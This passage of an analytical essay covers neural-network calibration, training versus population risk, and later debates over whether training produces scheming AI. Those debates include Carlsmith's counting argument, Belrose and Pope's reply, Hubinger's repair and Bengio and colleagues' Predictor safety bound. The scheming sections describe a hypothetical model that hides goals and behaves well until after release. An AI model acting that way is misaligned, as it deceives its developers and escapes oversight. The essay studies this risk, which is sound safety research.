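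- In the run with repeated images, both the training ECE and the test ECE stayed below 0.05 for roughly the first 1,000 batches, even while the test error was above 20%. By batch 992 the network was giving most of its predictions a confidence of 0.9 or more. By batch 4,032 its training error and training ECE were approaching zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error.
- In the run with fresh images, the test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 throughout a wide range of test errors.
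- When they trained eight networks on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, the networks with higher final test errors also had higher test ECEs, roughly in proportion.

This experiment is the best evidence in this literature for the two-risk account, since the same architecture was calibrated or overconfident depending on whether its images repeated. Architecture may still matter, but it isn't needed to explain the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether repetition or the small number of distinct images caused the overconfidence, because the two changed together. It also used no data augmentation, and the images were small and synthetic. A version with ten categories and 25,000 images gave similar results.

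The training ECE was close to zero across architectures, model sizes and sample sizes, including in networks that still made many training errors. This supports the second step of the three-step argument, that training makes the easy improvements, as long as the improvements are to the training risk.

Carrell and colleagues also report a regularity. In their experiments the calibration gap was never larger than the ordinary generalisation gap in error:

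|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|.

The calibration gap did not exceed the gap in accuracy at any point in training for several convolutional architectures, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. The paper presents this inequality as an observation with unknown limits, and in some cases it holds automatically. If a classifier gives every answer the same confidence, its calibration error is the distance from that confidence to its accuracy, so the calibration gap cannot exceed the gap in accuracy. Once the training error and training ECE are both near zero, the inequality only requires the test ECE not to exceed the test error, which is true of any classifier that is overconfident at every confidence level. The results from earlier in training and from the run with fresh images are more informative.

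The inequality can fail when changes in accuracy cancel out. Suppose a classifier gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.6 and the other half 0.9, and that on the training data 60% of the first group and 90% of the second are right. If those rates are 80% and 70% on new data, overall accuracy is 75% in both cases, so the gap in error is zero, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. The experiments suggest that such cancellation is uncommon in real networks, at least on new data from the same source.

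A small gap in error isn't necessary for calibration, either. If we lower the earlier classifier's confidence from 0.99 to 0.90, it becomes perfectly calibrated on new cases, while the gap in error stays at 10 percentage points. It is then underconfident on its training cases, with a training ECE of 0.10.

### Stopping at the lowest validation loss

Practitioners often keep the version of the network with the lowest loss on a validation set. Berta and colleagues found that this only partly removes the problem, even though the validation loss estimates the population risk.

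One experiment split the validation loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how well the forecasts separate the categories. The two errors reached their lowest values at different epochs. The network may become overconfident on new images while still getting better at telling the categories apart. Neither error was at its minimum at the epoch with the lowest total loss.

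In their example of two normally distributed classes, rescaling a linear model's weights can remove its calibration error without changing its refinement error. The model is calibrated when the length of its weight vector, on a suitable scale, equals a number a that measures how well its direction matches the best one. Suppose a is 2, which gives an error rate of about 16%, but the length is 4. All the log-odds are then twice what they should be, so events with a forecast of 0.98 happen only 88% of the time. The direction and the length need not reach their best values at the same time.

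The image experiments covered two kinds of network, each trained ten times on each of three datasets. Temperature scaling lowered the test log loss even when training had stopped at the lowest validation loss. Choosing the epoch whose validation loss was lowest after temperature scaling lowered it further. On 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples each, both steps helped in most cases. Results were noisier on smaller datasets.

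A network can have the lowest validation loss of any version along its training path and still have a population risk that rescaling would easily lower. Training follows one path through the possible models, and the rescaled network is usually not on it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers an explanation of why language models are better calibrated than many image classifiers, which is that people who train language models stop before the test loss rises, whereas people who train classifiers often continue as long as the test error falls. This difference is probably part of the answer, but the results of Berta and colleagues suggest that stopping at the right time would not be enough if the model had made many passes over a small dataset. Training on mostly fresh text may matter more.

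### Testing whether language models are calibrated about answers

The same paper has the most extensive test on language models. Its theory predicts that a model trained with log loss will be calibrated when it can easily predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to end up giving each possible answer.

The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and factual questions selected for difficulty (SimpleQA). They tested both base models, which have only had pretraining, and instruct models, which have had further training to follow instructions. Each prompt contained five worked examples that led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing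 out its reasoning (a chain of thought). The two model types and three answer styles made six configurations. The researchers used chains of thought only for the mathematics, and ran more than 650 evaluations.

They estimated confidence by sampling:

1. For each question, they drew 50 responses from the model at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.
2. They grouped responses with the same meaning. For short mathematical answers and chains of thought, a program extracted the final answer and compared it directly. In the other cases, another language model extracted the answers, and for trivia and factual questions it also judged which ones were equivalent.
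3. The share of responses in the largest group was the model's confidence, and they checked whether that group's answer was right.
4. Over up to 10,000 questions per dataset, they compared confidence with accuracy, using a version of ECE that smooths over neighbouring confidences instead of sorting them into bins.

If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. The method has a small bias towards overconfidence, for the same reason that training risk is too low on average. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability one half. The larger group in a sample of 50 then has an average share of about 0.56, although its answer is right only half the time. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look slightly overconfident on such questions.

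The next table gives the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory predicts calibration only in the first two rows.

| Configuration | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruct, word or phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
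| Instruct, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruct, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The fourth row needs caution because formatting may account for part of these errors. An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model nearly always gives the same answer to a question and that answer is nearly always wrong. The researchers note that Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word. The researchers discarded those responses, and the ones that remained may not have been typical.

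The first prediction, that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, held in nearly all evaluations on all four datasets. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and more accurate base models were not better calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size, but those studies used the probability of the next token. The wording of the answer made little difference to calibration, as the theory also predicts.

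These results fit the two-risk account, but they don't test it the way the experiment with cars and trucks did, because the researchers did not compare a model trained on fresh text with the same model trained repeatedly on a small collection. All four question sets are also public, so some of the questions may have been in the pretraining text. A model that had memorised their answers would be confident and right, and so would look calibrated.

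The theory covers only questions that resemble part of the pretraining data, so the researchers say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, would not count against it. This restriction is reasonable, but it could excuse many failures unless someone specifies in advance which question sets it excludes.

### When training rewards something else

The second prediction was that reinforcement learning and similar methods can break calibration. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Finite data need not be the cause, because these methods change the quantity that training optimises.

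Suppose that the evidence supports answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and that a model gives A with probability q. Under log loss, the best q is 0.6. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q is 1. The best model gives A every time and is right 60% of the time, so its sampled confidence is too high by 0.4. More data would not help, because this model is optimal for the whole population. The reward has the same flaw as soft-error, which also improves when a classifier becomes more confident than it should be.

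*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) treats it as established that reinforcement learning with binary rewards worsens calibration. Its remedy adds a second reward that favors right answers that agree with the model's other attempts at the question and wrong answers that disagree with them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also blame binary rewards in their position paper, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. They distinguish confidence in an answer from other kinds of calibration, such as matching a distribution that the prompt asks for. For instance, when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, one chat model put more than 60% of its probability on 5.

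Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests score answers. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, with one point for a right answer, minus nine for a wrong one and none for "I don't know". Answering would then score better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 90%. But a model that is 95% sure of an answer would still score best by giving it every time, so this scoring would discourage guessing when unsure without calibrating the confidence measured by sampling the model's answers.

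"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reprints two histograms from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which show the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and it became less so after reinforcement learning. Both histograms are for the same base model, so differences in architecture or pretraining data can't explain the change. But they cover only one model, and each answer was a single letter, so the model didn't have to predict how it would word its answer.

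*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it. The first was fine-tuned on example answers with log loss. The second had the same training, then was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers using direct preference optimisation. The base model and the first fine-tuned model were better calibrated than the second, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that the training objective matters more to calibration than whether a model has been fine-tuned.

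The comparison doesn't completely rule out finite data as the cause, because the third model was also trained further on a limited set of examples. Berta and colleagues cite several studies in which well-calibrated pretrained models lost their calibration during fine-tuning, and they blame repeated passes over the data. The decomposition by Carrell and colleagues could help separate the effect of finite data from that of the objective. In either case, a fine-tuned model should be overconfident on new questions, but on its own fine-tuning questions it should be calibrated if finite data were responsible and overconfident if the objective were. None of these studies reports a language model's calibration on both sets of questions.

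### Reasoning and long texts

The third prediction was that chains of thought can break calibration, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. As predicted, the base models' calibration errors in the table above rose from at most 0.031 to at least 0.202 with chains of thought.

However, the base models became underconfident. On the school mathematics problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave other answers. If 60% of the attempts at every question reach the right answer, accuracy is 100% but confidence is 60%. The instruct models with chains of thought were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on the harder ones. Finite data doesn't explain the base models' errors well, because overfitting a small training set would normally cause overconfidence. A changed objective doesn't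 explain them well either. The easy-gains assumption fails here because the model can't easily make the improvement.

The researchers tested this explanation directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give, whether or not they were right. Across the 15 combinations of model and answer style, the models were better calibrated where the add-on predicted their answers well. But the cases with poor predictions were the chain-of-thought cases and one other, in which the smallest model answered in sentences. The correlation therefore depends heavily on the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, which also differ in other ways, including length.

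Text length could itself matter. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) study texts of up to 1,024 tokens. They compare a model's log loss on human text, L, with its entropy, H, the average negative log probability it assigns to its own output. A model is entropy-calibrated if L and H are equal.

This condition, too, says that a particular change would not lower the population risk. Raise the model's probability for every complete text to the power β, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The expected log loss becomes

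βL + log Σ p̂(y)^β,

where the sum is over all possible texts y. Its slope at β = 1 is L − H. If the entropy is too high, some β slightly above 1 would lower the expected log loss, just as some rescaling factor would when δ isn't zero.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming problems. The models' entropies were well above their log losses, and the difference grew as the texts became longer. The researchers attribute this to accumulating errors, since each slightly odd token becomes part of the context for the next one. The same process could make the final answers of a long chain of thought vary more, which would also make a model underconfident. The add-on experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the one based on prediction, except in the one case where the small model answered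 in sentences.

Cao and colleagues tried a simple change, lowering the temperature at each token separately, with values from 0.95 down to 0.8. This reduced the entropy but raised the log loss, so training had left no gain to be made this way. The change with β does lower the log loss, but it requires a sum over every possible text, which is far too much computation. They prove that a procedure needing less computation could correct the entropy without raising the log loss, given accurate predictions of how uncertain the rest of each text will be, but they consider it impractical. These results fit the view that training makes the easy improvements and leaves the difficult ones unmade.

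Calibration of this kind improves slowly with model size. In the newer model families, ten times as many parameters reduced the error by about 26% on articles and stories and by about 55% on code. In the older families, the reductions were roughly zero and 37%. The researchers compare these rates with a simplified model in which a text goes wrong whenever it includes a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of an error falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For code, α is about 1.5, and a thousand times as much data would cut the chance by a factor of ten. For the stories, α is about 1.1, and the same cut would take about ten billion times as much data.

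In the simplified model, the problem comes from finite data, because there are always more rare items that training has barely covered. The derivation with β suggests a computational obstacle instead, and both could contribute. Larger models are usually also trained on more data, and the developers of three of the four families have not published their training details. Cao and colleagues suggest that changes in the data may explain why the newer families improve faster. They call for experiments with controlled data mixtures, which could separate the effects of model size, the amount of data and its composition.

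## Arguments about whether training returns a model with hidden goals

Some safety researchers worry that training could return a schemer, a model that behaves well in training to gain power later for its own goals. A schemer would have low training risk. If it also behaved well on new inputs from the training distribution, its population risk would be low too, and an ordinary test set could not distinguish it from a model without a hidden goal. Removing the hidden goal would then lower neither risk, so the first step of the three-step argument fails.

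### Carlsmith's counting argument

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines an argument that training will return a schemer by default. Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as collecting those coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins now. So more schemers than non-schemers score well, and other things being equal, we should expect training to return a schemer. The argument assumes that scheming would work, for instance because playing along protects the model's goal from further changes.

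In reinforcement learning, the negative of the average reward over the training episodes plays the role of training risk. The counting argument's premise is that many schemers get high reward in training, but its conclusion is about which model training returns. The argument therefore also needs a claim about how training selects among models that score equally well. Carlsmith calls the version that goes directly from the numbers of models to the conclusion the "strict counting argument", and is unsure how to make sense of that step. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants of each kind is a poor guide to where he ate.

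Carlsmith also points out that counting arguments can leave out how strongly training selects. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. But a step can do this only if training treats the two kinds of goal differently. If schemers and non-schemers give identical outputs on every training input, their training risks are equal, and the selection has to come from something other than training risk.

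Carlsmith distinguishes contributors to reward from extra criteria. A contributor to reward affects which model training returns only by changing the model's score. For example, a simpler goal might take up fewer parameters and leave more for the task, while a schemer's planning might use computation that the task needs. These are claims about training risk, and researchers could test them by comparing losses. An extra criterion affects the choice even between models with the same score, and can sometimes lead training to return the model that fits the data less well. Claims about extra criteria are claims about the learning procedure, like the earlier result that gradient descent splits the weight equally between two identical features.

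Carlsmith finds the version called the "hazy counting argument" persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility that it produces a schemer deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on unseen inputs. So more networks overfit than generalise, and we should expect training to return one that overfits.

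One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Among all the functions that answer the training problems correctly, only about one in 10^185,000,000 gets more than half of the other problems right. Yet trained networks generalise to new problems.

Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize poorly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a validation set. The networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test set where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to these networks in parameter space and reached 98.5%.

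Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides the outcomes. If the only outcomes were "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event would have a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

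The parody refutes the strict counting argument, because the same inference leads from true premises to a false conclusion. It gives much less support to the 0.1% figure, because overfitting and scheming affect different risks. Suppose each addition problem also has a date, and all the training and test problems are dated before the network's release.

| Network | Training error | Error on new problems before release | Error after release |
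|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stores the 992 training answers and otherwise guesses | 0 | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Adds correctly until release, then gives wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If we give each network a prior probability of one third, a perfect score on new problems from before the release rules out the second and leaves the other two at one half each. The success of deep learning on test data is mostly evidence of this kind. It shows that, among models with low training risk, training strongly favours those with low population risk, but it doesn't distinguish the first network from the third, because they have the same training risk and the same population risk.

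Evidence from other distributions is more useful. Belrose and Pope mention work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance very well across many tasks, even when the test set looks fairly different. A commenter on the essay describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin, and both policies had the same population risk on those levels. Moving the coin to a random position in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The agent could have learned some strange rule that fitted only the new episodes but didn't, which suggests that training favours simple rules over most of the alternatives. However, the developers had to know which two policies to separate before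 they could make this fix.

Belrose and Pope also argue that training is biased against scheming in particular. Neural networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. An argument about the third network in the table needs a claim like this about extra criteria. But Belrose and Pope state theirs only briefly, and a release date needn't be a subtle sign.

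They also object, more philosophically, that a model's goals are just a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. If so, there is no separate list of goals from which training picks one, and counting goals is a mistake. This would weaken Carlsmith's argument, but it wouldn't rule out the third network, because the table describes that network entirely by its behaviour.

### Counting programs instead of functions

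Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper that introduced the modern idea of scheming, replied that the parody counts the wrong things. According to comments on the essay, the repaired argument counts the programs or parameter settings that implement each function. Simple functions have more such implementations, so this count predicts that networks will generalise.

Suppose training were equally likely to return any program of a given length that fits the data. A rule that takes k bits to specify leaves the other bits free, so its share of all programs of that length is 2^−k. Storing 992 separate answers takes about 14,200 bits. If a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, it is about 2^13,200 times as common as any particular stored table.

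The same method can still favour schemers. Suppose a schemer's goal takes k bits to specify. Each such goal has a share of 2^−k, but there are 2^k of them, so their shares add up to 1 and the schemers' combined share depends only on the c bits needed for the machinery of scheming. A model with the intended goal needs h bits to specify that goal. Schemers are therefore more common if c is smaller than h. With c = 50 and h = 60, they are about 1,000 times more common. One commenter illustrates this with a program that takes its goal from whatever is in an unused part of memory. The program can be shorter because it doesn't specify the goal itself, just as "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness".

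Nobody knows c or h for a neural network. The same commenter accepts that effective deception and long-term planning are rare among random networks, which makes c large. But a very capable model would already have these abilities for other reasons, so scheming might need only a few more bits. On the other hand, many goals besides the intended one might lead a model to score well without scheming, which would reduce h. Belrose and Pope also doubt that idealised programs are a good guide to gradient descent.

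The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is one third if you choose the chord's endpoints at random, one half if you choose a point along a radius, and one quarter if you choose the midpoint inside the circle. The question has no answer without a sampling method, and the post argues that the same is true of questions about a "random" AI system.

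A commenter replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share under almost any reasonable sampling method. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. In the author's example, most possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce something without legs, but it isn't hard for selection to produce legs. The author still allows that counting provides some evidence, though less the further the sampling method is from real training. This seems right. Hubinger's repair answers the parody, but the argument then depends on how gradient descent chooses between models with equal risk, which was the original question.

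### Being right on every data point

Another argument would rule out hidden goals. In supervised learning, perfect loss seems to require the right answer on every data point, however rare, so a model with perfect loss could not misbehave on any of them. The first claim came up in a forum exchange about how to define "outer alignment", which is roughly whether the training objective is the right one. One participant wanted a definition that would set generalisation problems aside. Another replied that the claim holds only when identical data points always have the same label, which in real datasets is an artefact of having finite data.

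The example was a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. Scans contain so much detail that the same image probably never occurs twice in a dataset, so a model can be right about every training case. With unlimited data, images would repeat, and some copies would come from patients with cancer and others from patients without it. The model would then have to predict the more common answer for each image or, under log loss, a probability.

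Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain image have cancer. If the image occurs only once in the training data, a model can reach a training log loss of zero on it, but the model's population log loss on such images is at least 0.611. A forecast of 0.7 achieves that minimum. If only 20% of patients with the image have cancer at the hospital that deploys the model, the same forecast has an expected log loss of 1.035 there, about twice the best possible 0.500.

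This happens when the chance of cancer given the image changes. If only the frequency of the image changed, 0.7 would still be the best forecast for it. But real learners treat many different images alike, a point also made in the reply. The best forecast for a group of images therefore depends on the mix of images in it, just as the restaurant's overall no-show rate depends on its mix of phone and online bookings.

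The argument nearly works for hidden goals if the model exactly minimises population risk. With a strictly proper loss and a rich enough class, the model then gives the true probability on every input with a positive chance of occurring. A hidden goal could change its outputs only on inputs with no chance of occurring in training, such as dates after the release. Achieving the lowest possible training risk guarantees much less, since training risk covers only the training inputs. A model with almost the lowest population risk can still be badly wrong on rare inputs, as the leap-day model is.

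### A target that is neither risk

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing what training aims at. Its Predictor assigns probabilities to statements such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The training data distinguish direct observations from records that someone made a claim, so that the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training uses a fixed dataset and a prior distribution over causal models of the world, which together determine a Bayesian posterior, Pₙ, that gives the probability of each statement given the data. The objective J is zero if the Predictor Q matches Pₙ on every query, and positive otherwise.

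This objective differs from both training risk and population risk, as the fair coin that showed 7 heads in 10 tosses illustrates. If the prior treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, the posterior probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 0.667. Let J be the squared distance from that number.

| Forecast | Training risk | Population risk | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, the observed frequency | 0.2100 | 0.2900 | 0.0011 |
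| 0.5, the true probability | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.0278 |
| 0.667, the posterior | 0.2111 | 0.2778 | 0 |

Bengio and colleagues turn generalisation into a question of optimisation by making Pₙ the target. The data and the prior define Pₙ completely, so a model can't match it too closely, though it can overfit its training data. Any difference between Q and Pₙ comes from too little computation. More data would change Pₙ but would not remove the difference.

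The move works in Bengio and colleagues' safety argument because they also use Pₙ to judge what happens when someone deploys the Predictor. If the dataset contains no sign of some hazard, Pₙ may give that hazard a very low probability, and a Predictor that matches Pₙ would count as safe. They acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether Pₙ accounts for the relevant hazards.

The safety argument also involves a population, because J is an average over a distribution of training queries. A low J limits the errors on queries from that distribution. The argument requires safety-related queries to make up some minimum share of the distribution because, as with the subgroups of bookings earlier, the smaller their share is, the larger the errors that a low J allows on them.

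People who use the system will choose their own queries, perhaps from a very different distribution. For this case, the paper assumes (Assumption 4.13) that as training continues, the share of deployment queries on which Q differs from Pₙ by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero. From this it derives what it calls epistemic caution, meaning that cases where Q is confident and Pₙ is not become vanishingly rare. The derivation is short because any such case requires a sizeable difference between Q and Pₙ, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumption. The assumption plays the same role as the linking premise, but connects two distributions of queries instead of a sample and its population. It also allows large errors on a small share of queries, as the researchers acknowledge.

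### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training ends at Pₙ, it passes through many imperfect Predictors first. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the chance that a Predictor is dangerous at any step. The designers specify a harmful event H. A guardrail uses the Predictor itself to estimate how much releasing each answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of H. If the estimated increase reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. They count a Predictor as dangerous if, according to Pₙ, deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a separate limit for the whole deployment.

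They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their value of J. The theorem states that at every training step

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when training begins and the parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. The proof multiplies the two for each band and averages over the bands. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training raises this share at most a thousandfold, the chance that training returns a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

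R_shell also comes from a counting argument, this time in favour of safety. Bengio and colleagues restrict the theorem to harms that need many coordinated errors. In their example, harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 safety-critical turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made each error and the errors were independent, only 10^−20,000 of the Predictors would make them all. This calculation illustrates the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one internal feature of a neural network can affect thousands of answers. If one Predictor in a million had a feature that lowered every estimate of harm far enough, R_shell would be at least 10^−6, however many errors the harm required. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues make a related concession that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie along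 directions in which the loss hardly changes.

C_bad supplies the claim about selection that the strict counting argument lacks. Formally, C_bad need only be finite, which isn't enough for a useful bound. If R_shell were 10^−20,000 and C_bad were 10^20,000, the bound would be 1. The case for a small C_bad rests on what the paper calls consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of deploying it. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some feature that affects the updates. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether gradients or other quantities available to the optimiser can predict proxies for danger among Predictors with similar losses. They accept that neither factor can be computed directly, and that searching for dangerous Predictors could refute a claim that R_shell is small but couldn't establish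 it.

They reply to several objections:

- A system trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable. They answer that the dataset is fixed during training, so influencing the world earns the Predictor nothing.
- A hidden optimiser might emerge by accident. It would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which the bound treats in the same way as any other cause.
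- Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Their system treats a published prediction as an intervention, and any choice between several self-fulfilling predictions follows explicit, audited rules.
- A network may have beliefs that its answers don't reveal. They require it to state the assumptions behind its reasoning in ordinary language, but concede that this only partly solves the problem, since some internal representations may have no verbal form.

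The first reply removes an important incentive, but it concerns only what training rewards. The second depends entirely on R_shell and C_bad being small.

Those who reject the claim about C_bad can rely instead on a simpler result about what happens as computation grows without bound. This result requires Q to approach Pₙ and Pₙ to be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee that safety. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the increases added up, the probability of H would rise from 0.01% to 69%. How to relate the limit for each answer to the limit for the whole deployment is an open question. The other open questions are the effects of finite computation, hostile queries, several interacting Predictors, and a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to cause harm.

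### Which population matters

Population risk is defined relative to a distribution, here the training distribution. If no input is more than C times as likely in deployment as in training, and losses can't be negative, the expected loss in deployment is at most C times the population risk. If deployment includes inputs that never occur in training, no such C exists, and low population risk doesn't limit the loss on those inputs. A schemer that waits for the release date relies on such inputs, since nothing in training shows that the date has passed.

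Optimisation can change the distribution too. Developers often train a reward model to predict how much people will like each output, then train another model to score well on those predictions. Suppose the restaurant manager's reward model predicts customers' satisfaction with reminder messages on a scale from 0 to 1. In the population used for training, 99.9% of the messages are polite and have a true satisfaction of 0.7. The other 0.1% threaten a fine and have a true satisfaction of 0. The reward model correctly predicts 0.7 for the polite messages but predicts 0.9 for the threats.

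The reward model's average error over the population is only 0.0009. But if the manager's software always sends the message with the highest predicted satisfaction, every customer receives a threat, and satisfaction is 0 when it could have been 0.7. This shortfall from the best available choice is called regret. Threats are now 1,000 times as common as before, and the average error has risen by the same factor, to 0.9. Low error on the reward model's training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee low regret after optimisation, even when the error is averaged over the whole population and not just a sample. To guarantee an error below 0.1 on messages as rare as the threats originally were, the manager would need an average error below 0.0001 on the training distribution.

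Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, extend this kind of concern to training as a whole. They reject the assumption that a trained model minimises its population objective, and divide the shortfall into three parts. Approximation error comes from the limits of the model class, estimation error from using a finite sample, and optimisation error from not reaching the minimum of the training objective. They measure all three by the population objective and describe each as non-negative.

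Optimisation error can be negative. In the coin example, the empirical risk minimiser is 0.7, with a population risk of 0.29. Stopping early at 0.6 gives a population risk of 0.26, so the optimisation error is −0.03. Stopping at 0.5 would give an optimisation error of −0.04, exactly cancelling the estimation error of 0.04. Real models are still unlikely to reach the population minimum, but better optimisation of the training objective doesn't always bring a model closer to it.

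Maier and colleagues treat estimation error as a second source of misspecification, alongside the difficulty of writing down what developers want. In both cases training optimises a proxy that differs from the goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the mathematical results they cite, selecting harder on the proxy continues to help if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies between proxy and goal, but can lead to worse results on the goal if the discrepancies are more common.

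For example, suppose that the proxy equals the goal for almost all candidate models, and that the goal is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exceptions are one candidate in 10,000, which have a goal value of −5 but a proxy value of 5. The top 1% of candidates by proxy have an average goal value of about 2.6. The top 0.01% have an average of about −5, because nearly all of them are these exceptions.

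Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can determine in advance when further optimisation will begin to do harm, because nobody can write down the true goal. They expect that humans would eventually lose control of increasingly autonomous systems, and they call for limiting optimisation, for instance by stopping training early or restricting model size.

They suggest that the same reasoning applies when the proxy is the training objective and the goal is the population objective, but the argument is much weaker in this case. The discrepancy is the generalisation gap, which can't exceed 1 if the loss lies between 0 and 1, and for some model classes uniform convergence keeps it small for every model. Fresh examples from the same distribution also show when further training starts to do harm, as validation data did for the image classifiers. No such examples exist for human intentions that nobody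 can score, or for situations that will arise only after release. Stopping early can reduce estimation error, as it does for the coin, but that is no reason to expect it to remove a hidden goal that affects neither risk.
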